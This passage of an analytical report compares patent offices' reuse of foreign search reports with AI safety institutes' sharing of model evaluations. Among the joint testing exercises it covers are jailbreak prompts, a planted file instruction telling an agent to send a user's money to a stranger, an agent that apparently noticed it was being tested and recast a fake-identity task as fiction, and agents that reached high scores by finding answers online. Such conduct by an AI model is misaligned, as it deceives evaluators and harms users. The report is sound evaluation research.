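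Other countries had practical difficulties. About 80% of Canada's national applications came through the treaty, so its office feared it would get too many requests and wanted to be able to suspend the scheme. The Swiss and South African offices did not examine inventive step, so they would have had to opt out.

The American delegation replied that sovereignty was not at stake because, under the PPH, an applicant accepts fewer and narrower claims in return for faster examination. WIPO's secretariat added that the proposal dealt only with speed and left the examination itself to national law. Neither answer satisfied the critics. Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Members Debate Reduction Of PCT Fees; Send Back PPH Proposal* quotes the draft summary of the meeting, which mentions concerns about "national sovereignty" and the quality of faster examination.

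At the same meeting, developed countries made similar objections to a different American proposal, which would have required applicants to answer an international examiner's criticisms when their applications reached a national office. Germany did not want the treaty to affect national offices' power to decide the penalties for applicants who failed to reply. The European Patent Office was willing to require a reply only to its own reports. FICPI worried that compulsory reliance on international reports would make patents less certain by replacing national searches that often complement one another.

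Britain and the United States tried again in 2014. Kenya, speaking for the African Group, called the proposal premature, and Brazil and India repeated their opposition. According to *WIPO Rediscovers Consensus As Delegates Agree PCT Amendments* (Saez, 2014), several developing countries also asked for a diplomatic conference. Members could not reach a consensus.

By 2021 Japan and South Korea had joined as sponsors, and most delegations that spoke supported the idea. Some supporters wanted the power to suspend faster examination in particular fields of technology or to limit each applicant's requests. WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2021) lists many objections from one unnamed delegation, which argued, for example, that the scheme would give the PPH coercive power and weaken developing countries in trade negotiations.

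Its most persuasive objection was that applicants might prefer authorities that find less. Applicants can often choose which authority does the international search, and a report that cites only background documents, those marked A, would now earn faster treatment. A national examiner can remove much of the benefit of choosing a lenient authority by searching again, but not if they trust the report.

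The sponsors put every flexibility that members had requested into a new draft, but decided not to submit it because each office could have chosen a different combination of requirements, which would have confused applicants. WIPO's *Formal Integration of the Patent Prosecution Highway into the PCT* (2022) requests only a workshop instead. The exceptions needed to win every government's consent had removed most of the uniformity that made a treaty rule attractive.

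The PPH continued to grow outside the treaty, and Brazil itself joined the Global PPH in July 2024 (Trench Rossi Watanabe, *BPTO joins the Global PPH program*). *Brazil's Integration into the Global PPH* (Pinho and Mourao, 2024) describes a late rule change that excluded telecommunications patents for the first quarter of 2025. Brazil kept control of the terms because it could make that change by ordinance, without asking its partners to amend a treaty.

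### Standards that differ on purpose

The objection about harmonisation is strongest where a country has deliberately made patents harder to get. Section 3(d) of India's Patents Act, which parliament strengthened in 2005, bars patents on new forms of a known substance unless they are significantly more effective. The aim is to stop drug companies from extending their monopolies with minor variations on old medicines.

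The best-known case concerned Glivec, a leukaemia drug made by the Swiss company Novartis. Novartis sought an Indian patent on a particular crystalline form of the active ingredient, imatinib mesylate, which it had already patented in many other countries, including the United States. It offered evidence that the body absorbed about 30% more of the new form than of imatinib itself. In April 2013 India's Supreme Court refused the patent. It held that a medicine's effectiveness meant its therapeutic effect, and that better absorption alone did not prove an improvement in that effect.

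The American and Indian decisions could both be correct, because the two countries had made different choices about how to reward drug companies and how much patients should pay. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, allows such choices. It requires members to grant patents for inventions that are new, inventive and industrially applicable, but does not define those terms. In 2014 India argued that the PPH proposal would reduce this freedom by encouraging patent offices to reuse foreign work without examining applications further.

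The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, has long urged its members to use that freedom. In 2007 Carlos Correa, later its executive director, wrote guidelines that advised examiners to apply strict standards to new forms, doses and combinations of known drugs. An examiner who follows these guidelines will often disagree with American or European colleagues about the same application.

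The PPH's supporters answer that the later office still makes its own decision, and Glivec shows that this can be more than a formality. India refused the patent despite grants elsewhere. But a cancer patients' association and several makers of generic drugs had opposed the application at the patent office and supplied arguments against it, so the refusal did not depend on an examiner noticing the problem unaided. The outcome of an obscure application with no organised opponents depends much more on the examiner.

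### Whose application waits

Faster treatment for one applicant means a longer wait for others. The African Group objected that the proposal would give foreign applicants preference over local ones (Knowledge Ecology International, *Africa Group Statement on the Formal Integration of PPH system to PCT*, 2014). The rule would have applied to everyone, but an inventor in Nairobi who files only in Kenya has no favourable international report to present. In most developing countries, foreigners file most of the international applications that reach the national office.

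The size of this effect depends on how many applicants jump the queue. Suppose an office receives and examines 1,000 applications a year and has 3,000 waiting, so an ordinary applicant waits three years. If 100 applications a year go straight to the front, examiners have time for only 900 of the others, and the ordinary wait grows by four months.

The actual numbers were lower. The European Patent Office estimated in 2013 that the proposal would affect about 5% of applications, which in this example would add two months to the wait. In 2014 WIPO reported about 6,300 PPH requests based on international reports, compared with nearly 540,000 entries into national procedures. That share, 1.2%, would add about two weeks. The delay would be shorter still if the international report saved the examiner time.

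Supporters also point out that participation is voluntary, so an office can limit requests or decline to take part. This is a good answer for the existing PPH, under which Brazil has capped requests. It was weaker for early versions of the treaty proposal, which would have required an office to take part unless it gave notice that its law was incompatible. A government with a long queue but no conflicting law might have struggled to justify such a notice.

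### Deference without a duty

The hardest objection to answer is that small offices will follow large ones whatever the law requires. Peter Drahos, an Australian scholar of regulation, makes this case in *The Global Governance of Knowledge* (2010), a study of patent offices in 45 countries. He argues that the American, European and Japanese offices have drawn developing countries' offices into a common system by building what he calls technocratic trust.

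The process doesn't require a treaty obligation. A large office trains a small office's examiners and provides search software, databases and manuals. The examiners learn the large office's methods and come to respect its expertise. When they later face a difficult application and a long queue, they see a European grant as sufficient reason to grant the patent too. Drahos thinks this mainly benefits multinational companies, because examiners who trust the large offices' decisions are less likely to ask whether a patent serves their own country's public.

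Staff numbers make the argument plausible. At Brazil's 2017 rate of 55 decisions per examiner, an office with ten examiners could decide 550 applications a year. If it received 2,000, it could either let its queue grow by 1,450 a year or shorten the work by following foreign results. Its examiners would be legally free to disagree with Japan's patent office, but they would have little time to look for grounds to do so.

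Drahos's evidence is better at explaining how deference can arise than at measuring the harm it does. To show harm, a researcher would need to know how often the same examiners would have decided differently with more time. Some deference is sensible, since an examiner who has never worked on semiconductors may make fewer mistakes by following a specialist. It becomes a problem when the specialist has missed something or applied a different law.

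The African Group said that to rely on a report without simply obeying it, an examiner must be able to judge its contents and the criteria behind it, and to recognise its gaps so that she can search only for what is missing. The authority that issued the report should also be open to corrections from her office. The group said that these conditions did not yet exist, and feared that relying on reports too early would keep small offices from developing the skills.

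The opposing view is that without international reports, these offices would have less to work with. WIPO's 2018 paper notes that a report saves a small office time and expensive database searches, and can teach its examiners how to search in unfamiliar fields. Guatemala, which belonged to the group of critics in 2010, called the treaty extremely useful to its very small office, and Mexico credited international reports with helping reduce its delays. A report can therefore help an examiner challenge an applicant, even if she seldom disagrees with the report itself.

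The dispute is partly about whether training should come before offices extend reliance. The critics wanted richer countries to help build examining skills first, while the sponsors thought offices could begin with the reports they already had. In 2014 the Committee for Technical Assistance still did not exist, and the United States had reservations about convening it. That made it harder for the sponsors to persuade small offices that reliance would not replace training.

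### India's agreement with Japan

India opposed the treaty proposal but accepted a small PPH with Japan, a three-year pilot that began in December 2019. The Indian office capped requests at 100 a year and at ten from any one applicant. It accepted requests in fields such as electronics, computer science, mechanical engineering and metallurgy, but not in chemistry, pharmaceuticals or biotechnology. Japan's office accepted requests in every field.

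These limits dealt with two of the objections. Section 3(d) matters most for medicines, and a Japanese result on a medicine could not move an Indian application up the queue. The annual cap of 100 requests protected local applicants, since it was less than 0.4% of the about 28,000 international applications that entered the Indian procedure in 2012. India could choose these terms because it was making an agreement with one partner, whereas a treaty rule would have needed exceptions that suited everyone.

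The pilot is a weaker test of whether examiners defer, because it was small enough that they had time to examine each case fully. Computer science applications would be the best place to look for deference, because Indian law excludes computer programs "per se" and Japanese law is more generous to software. If Indian examiners almost always granted the software claims that the Japanese office had allowed, India's stricter rule was having little effect, even though every examiner was free to apply it. Regular refusals or narrower claims would show that examiners were using that freedom.

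Governments have kept the formal right to disagree in every arrangement of this kind. Keeping that right is easy, but using it takes examiners, time and access to evidence that the first office did not have. American examiners have these things, and they often object to claims that another office has allowed. Brazil limited its examiners' ability to disagree without any pressure from a treaty. Five years after helping to block the PPH proposal, it banned further searching in the backlog, which left examiners free to refuse a patent but not to look for new evidence against it.

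## What do AI safety institutes share today?

AI safety institutes share methods and test software most freely. They also exchange research findings and plan to exchange staff, and the American and British institutes have tested models together before release. The agreements their governments have announced do not require them to accept each other's results, so they have had no dispute like the one over the PPH. In the Network's joint exercises, teams that ran the same test on the same model sometimes got different scores and could not tell why from the scores alone.

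### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, as a pilot for the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and knew that some were probably too easy for the model. According to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes wanted to learn how to test jointly and did not expect to discover much about Llama.

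One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, has questions about short passages, including some whose answers are not in the passage, to test whether the model invents a reply. Its F1 score reflects both how much of the model's answer is correct and how much of the correct answer the model's answer includes.

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
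|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

For the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's reasoning differently, and they had set different limits on output length, so a model that reached the limit before stating its answer got no credit. An institute that had received only Singapore's first score would have thought the model got one problem in ten wrong, when the corrected figure was about one in 26.

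The gap on the reading test came from differences in method. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, more than twenty times the margin of error either team reported, so those margins evidently did not account for another team's choice of method. Both scores can be correct, since the British one shows how the model does with simple instructions and the American one is closer to the best it can do.

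### Safe answers in ten languages

The American team also tested Llama on a benchmark in 14 languages, with worked examples only in English. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Network members thought involving native speakers could help make such tests fairer, and the next exercise involved native speakers throughout.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led that exercise, and every member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes except the United States took part. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave a first account of it in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages.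 The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Staff at the institutes read the answers in the languages they knew and judged whether each was safe and relevant. On average they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, though the results do not show which model was which. Jailbreaking was the most effective way to get unacceptable answers. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models answered jailbreaking prompts acceptably only about half the time.

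A separate language model graded the same answers, to test whether it could replace human graders. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of hair from a man he named asked whether he could use it for a DNA test. The automated grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead. The disagreement rate for Japanese was larger than the 11-point gap between the two models' averages, so if most of the disagreements were in the same direction, the choice of grader could affect the results more than the choice of model.

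Human graders in different countries may also have to apply different laws. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts useless. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped someone copy the poem would not have helped them break Canadian law. The poem is still protected in Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death. An institute in Ottawa and one in London could therefore grade the same answer differently and both be right, as American and Indian officials could about Glivec.

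### Agents, bugs and chance

In July 2025 the same nine members published their largest exercise. It tested AI agents, models that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the work on cyber attacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* notes that the participants cared more about problems with the testing methods than about the scores.

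In tests for fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%.

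On some harmless tasks, the graders also failed agents that could not use their tools, so these low scores do not show that the agents were dangerous more than half the time. Failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at about 30% in English. A more capable agent might therefore pass more of the harmless tasks while completing more of the malicious ones, and its overall score would not show the change.

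The graders also had to decide what counted as harm. They disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two language models that graded the same tasks disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. A few agents seemed to notice they were being tested. One agreed to create a fake identity and apply for a US social security number, but described the task as an exercise about a fictional character.

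In the cyber-attack tests, British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models 119 hacking tasks and ran each task ten times. The code for the 40 hardest tasks came from the American centre, which did not take part. The teams then changed one setting at a time. Removing a single tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, but making the output more random reduced one model's success rate.

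Chance had a large effect on results for individual tasks. Of the 79 easier tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so with 39. If an agent has an even chance of solving a task, two institutes that each test it once will get different results half the time, even with identical settings. Five attempts reduced the uncertainty considerably, and another five reduced it only slightly more.

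The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the scores probably understate their ability. Someone has to read the logs to find such faults, because a failure caused by a missing file lowers the score as much as one caused by a lack of skill.

Some of the lessons soon went out of date. The teams limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and found that doubling the limit added almost no successes. They warned that this might not hold for better models. By mid-2026 the British institute had found that raising such limits did change how capable agents appeared, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. An institute that reused the 2025 limit could underestimate a newer model.

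### Testing new models together

The Network's exercises used models that were already available, but the American and British institutes have worked together on models before their release, under an agreement their governments signed in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described plans to share information on models' capabilities and risks, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The British institute's summary of the agreement also mentions sharing access to models.

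That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff from both had access for a limited period before the release and gave Anthropic their findings, according to the institutes' account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. In December they published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which they had also tested before its release.

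Their latest published joint test appears to be of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The two institutes published a preliminary assessment of its cyber abilities a week later, before the company had made the weights available for download. CAISI (2026), as the American centre then called itself, reports two main tests:

- ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the earlier Chinese model GLM-5.2. It never gained the power to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
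- "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The assessment discloses that the simulated network had no defenders and that the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted the institutes to a small selection of tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, while other models' ratings are based on more tasks. The institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, so an institute without that access could not repeat the comparison.

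The assessment attributes the results to both institutes together, which gives readers one clear finding but does not show whether the two would have got the same scores working separately. The Llama pilot was more informative on this question because each team reported its own score.

The British institute also tests new models without the Americans. In spring 2026 it examined the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that, after the Mythos test, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Those countries can read what the institute publishes, but the supply of results is uncertain. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the British institute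 might lose access to new models. By November the American centre had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

### What the common guidance covers

In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a guide, *Best Practice*, based on some of these lessons. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test other people's models, and covers tests that software can grade, most of which measure capabilities. The guide is advisory and sets up no procedure for checking whether evaluators follow it.

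The guide repeats the members' earlier advice to decide the purpose of a test first. Evaluators comparing models should grade all the answers the same way, but they may give different models different instructions if they want to see the best each can do. Following the guide would not have removed the gap on the Llama reading test but would have made it easier to explain, because each team would have recorded the instructions it tried and why it chose the final ones.

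The guide also tells evaluators to separate the questions they use for adjusting a test from those they use for the final score. Otherwise they may settle on instructions that suit those particular questions, and the score may overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the score. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave about 50 for scoring. If a model answered 70% of those correctly, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, compared with about 6 for all 200. The guide describes its percentages as only a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more.

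Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record all the settings and the versions of the model and test code. They should also state whether safeguards were on and which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform worse with some hosts than with others. If their results differ greatly from the developer's or from other published results, they should find out why before proceeding. An institute that did this would be using another's results to check its own.

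The guide leaves out several kinds of test that governments care about a great deal:

- tests of agents;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, such as making a weapon;
- assessments that need a specialist to judge the model's work.

It also does not cover how to interpret results. Two institutes could follow it exactly, agree that a model answered 67% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and still disagree about whether that was dangerous. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and refer readers to other publications on agents. The Kimi K3 assessment falls largely outside its scope, as does most of the Network's 2025 exercise. According to the AI Security Institute, the next round of guidance will emphasize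 what agents can do.

American officials also have political aims in this technical work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the American centre took part to support practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Countries can agree on how to record a test without sharing those aims, but they may find it harder to agree on what a result means for policy, which the guide does not try to settle.

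### How much to reveal about a test

The members agreed that others should be able to repeat a test, but they didn't settle which details evaluators should withhold. A detailed account of a dangerous capability can help someone reproduce it. Patent offices have a simpler task, because a search report mostly lists documents that are already public. The members also disagreed about how flexible a standard report form should be.

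The Canadian institute proposed an answer to the first problem in July. As the AI Security Institute summarises it, evaluators should be as open as possible about what a test is for and how it works, but should practise "selective disclosure" by withholding sensitive material, such as questions about chemical, biological or nuclear hazards, data for cyber tests, and successful ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Withholding it makes misuse less likely and, like Scale's decision to keep its chemistry questions private, keeps the test out of models' training data.

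The proposal is sensible for publication, but it makes results harder to check where mistakes would matter most. Suppose an institute reports that a model answered 40% of 200 secret questions about nerve agents. Readers could judge the general design and the sample size, but not whether the marking key had wrong answers to 30 questions or the grading software had misread the model's replies, as could happen with school maths problems in 2024. The American, British and Singaporean teams found their discrepancy only because they exchanged code and logs. An institute could give a trusted partner the material it withholds from the public, much as the European Patent Office exchanges unpublished search results with some national offices.

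### Agreements between institutes

Britain has made several agreements of its own with other countries to share knowledge about testing. These agreements include less about sharing the results of particular tests.

The UK's agreement with Australia, from May 2026, goes furthest of its recent ones. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share information on the capabilities of the most advanced models, work on good practice in testing and exchange research findings. The agreement also makes staff exchanges possible. The Australian Government (2026) adds joint research, but notes that its own institute was still being set up, so Australia may at first have more to learn from Britain than Britain from Australia.

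Germany joined the British arrangements a month later. The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, commits the two governments to share good practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. Germany had decided to create an institute only on 8 June (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*), and it does not belong to the Network in its own right. The statement also takes account of the powers that EU law gives the European Commission's AI Office, so a German institute could not simply agree to accept a British test in place of one that EU law required.

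Britain had already arranged to work with the French research institute Inria in February 2024 and with Canada's institute that spring. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes the Canadian partnership as part of a growing network of institutes. The American partnership has continued, although both institutes have changed their names. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* still named the American centre as an example of the technical authorities the institute had worked with.

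Staff exchanges could be more useful than the modest wording of these agreements suggests. An Australian tester who spent six months in London would see how British colleagues write instructions for a model and decide when an agent has failed, and could use that knowledge to interpret their later reports. Korean and American patent examiners reported a similar benefit from their visits. The agreements allow such exchanges but do not show how many have taken place.

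### How far institutes rely on each other

None of these agreements, exercises or joint reports records an institute accepting another's result in place of its own test. Institutes may do this informally, since one that drops a planned test because of a foreign report has no reason to announce it. Repeated testing is more common in the published record. The American and British institutes, for example, both tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July the AI Security Institute said it also intended to put Kimi K3 through the cyber tests it had used on those two models, once the weights were public.

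The institutes rely on each other's work within joint projects. In the exercises on languages and agents, Singapore ran the main tests and other institutes graded the answers without rerunning everything. On the cyber tasks, several institutes divided up the analysis, and the Kenyan, Canadian and Korean teams worked on results from tests that others had run. This division of work depended on everyone having access to the full record of what the models did. But nobody had to make a decision about a model based on the results, so the exercises did not test whether a government would act on another country's findings.

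Most of this sharing is closest to the patent offices' least binding arrangement, in which an examiner simply reads a foreign file. The joint tests resemble collaborative search. No institute has announced anything like the Vancouver Group's rule that an office must give reasons for adding to a partner's work.

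## Could an AI evaluation be reused the way a search report is?

A safety institute that wanted to use a foreign evaluation in place of its own test would first have to decide whether to believe it. Patent examiners have the same problem with a foreign search report, but they can resolve much of it by reading the documents it lists. An AI test score is harder to check because the only evidence for it is the run that produced it.

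### Checking a citation and checking a score

An American examiner who receives the Tokyo office's search report on the irrigation valve can open the cited plumbing manual and check whether it recommends return springs. If it does, her objection holds no matter how the Japanese examiner found the manual. She only has to trust that the Japanese search didn't miss anything relevant.

If British testers report that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, a Canadian colleague usually has to trust them or run the test again, because there is no document she can read to check the result.

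Most published results leave out information that another evaluator would need to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models, looking for a few basic settings such as the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators gave about a sixth of them.

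Readers can seldom compare two reports on the same model and benchmark, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. Safety institutes may also report more fully than the leaderboards that supplied some of the data.

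The closest equivalent of a cited document is the transcript, the full record of what a model received, did and produced. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a score was misleading and the transcripts showed why. Some agents scored too high because they had found the answers online or in a project's version history. Others scored too low because the grading software had a bug or counted refusals as failures. In a customer-service test for a fictional airline, errors and ambiguities in the tasks caused the test to underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading agents could solve a task five times out of five.

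The British institute and the American centre have worked on a common way to read these records. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure with code examples and common pitfalls. If both bodies followed it, a tester in Washington would know what a colleague in London had looked for.

Reading a transcript takes much longer than reading a patent, because an agent may take thousands of actions and produce millions of tokens. Reviewers often have another model search for suspicious passages, then check a sample of its judgements themselves. A transcript covers only what the model did in one set-up, so reviewers cannot tell from it what the model would have done with better instructions.

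### What a reusable report has to contain

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) had already made one detailed proposal in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The criteria cover the quality of the report, so a developer could meet them with a poor test. Together with the Network's guidance, they suggest that a second institute would need to know nine things.

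| What the report should state | What a second institute cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and how it differs from the public one | Tell whether the result applies to the model it is concerned about |
| Which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get around them | Distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that refuses to use it |
| The tools the model had, including internet access | Tell whether a missing tool caused a failure, or whether the model could have looked up the answer |
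| The prompts, including any worked examples | Repeat the test, or see whether the instructions were confusing |
| Elicitation effort: what the testers tried, for how long, and what they discarded | Judge how much more a determined user could get from the model |
| The computing budget for each task, and the number of attempts | Tell whether the model was unable to do the task or ran out of budget |
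| The answer format, marking key and grader | Compare the score with one from another version of the test |
| The transcripts | Find the bugs, refusals and shortcuts behind the score |
| The number of tasks and runs, with a margin of error | Distinguish a real difference from chance |

Developers have left out some of these even in their fuller reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, although the companies wrote them before the standard existed. None of them described the elicitation in full, gave an example question, or specified what result would have overturned the developer's conclusions.

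One of their examples shows how much the answer format can matter. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions that required it to pick one correct answer from a list. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An institute that had only OpenAI's figures could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

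When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer share them with an independent third party, such as a safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. A Canadian reader would then know that someone outside the company had seen the details, but would still be relying on the third party's judgement.

### When is it still the same model?

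To apply the PPH's matching rule, the American examiner can compare the American and Japanese claims word by word.

Two AI models are harder to compare. If a model is open-weight, two institutes can at least confirm that they downloaded identical files. If it is closed, they depend on the developer to tell them which version they have. That version may differ from the public one on purpose. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber abilities with internet access on and developers' cyber filters off, and acknowledges that the public does not get the models this way. OpenAI gave METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards.

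Even identical model files can perform differently, because an agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and feedback. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar experiment with three models, four scaffolds and the same 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's average score from 0.667 to 0.400. Fifteen tasks are too few to be sure of any single comparison, but the same scaffold was the worst for all three models.

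A strict rule would treat any change to the weights, safeguards or tools as creating a new model. Developers change these so often that many reports would expire soon after publication. A more practical rule would follow the PPH, which lets claims become narrower but not broader. Whether an old result still applies would then depend on what the testers found and on whether the change could have made the model more capable.

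| Change since the test | The testers found a dangerous ability | The testers found no such ability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a filter | The model still has the ability, but users may not be able to reach it | The result probably still applies |
| The developer removes a filter | The result still applies | The result applies only if the testers had also switched the filter off |
| The developer trains the model further | The result probably still applies, and repeating one task can confirm it | A new test is necessary |
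| The model gets new tools or a larger budget | The result still applies | A new test is necessary |

The rule would sometimes be wrong. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so training can remove a particular skill. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removed the safeguards also made it less capable.

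A second institute could guard against such surprises with a short bridging test that runs the old and new versions on the same small set of tasks. McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers who tested only an earlier version to estimate how its abilities differ from those of the version they release. If the scores were close, the institute would have some reason to keep using the old report. But small tests can miss moderate changes, and similar scores on easy tasks would be little evidence of similar performance on the hardest ones.

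### Finding an ability and failing to find one

As with a patent search, a report that something was found is easier to rely on than a report that nothing was. If a model takes over a simulated company network during a test, the tester knows it can do so at least sometimes, but if it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with those instructions, tools and budget.

A government would often most like to reuse findings of absence, because they are a reason to let a release go ahead without extra precautions. Patent offices also share such findings through the PPH, since a claim is allowable when the first examiner has found nothing that defeats it.

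The size of the computing budget can determine whether testers find an ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated that leading models had a time horizon on its cyber tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose a government took precautions against any model that could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. The same model, tested on the same tasks, would fall below that threshold with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

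About 8% of the tasks in that set had no successes until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two longer simulated attacks. Each time the budget increased by the same factor, the models made roughly the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of levelling off. The largest budget tested therefore did not reveal the most these models could do.

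A reader cannot correct for this by adding a fixed amount to a low score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares larger budgets, repeated attempts and feedback on whether an answer was correct, and finds that their value varies by benchmark. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computing, so an amount based on last year's models would be too small.

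Both recommend reporting how the score changes as the computing budget grows. If the score is still rising when the testers stop, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, a finding that the model lacks a capability is much more convincing, although a score can also level off because the instructions are poor or a tool is missing. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

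Testing thoroughly enough to show that a model lacks a capability is expensive. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. A small institute would save the most by reusing another institute's result, but it is also the least able to afford to check it.

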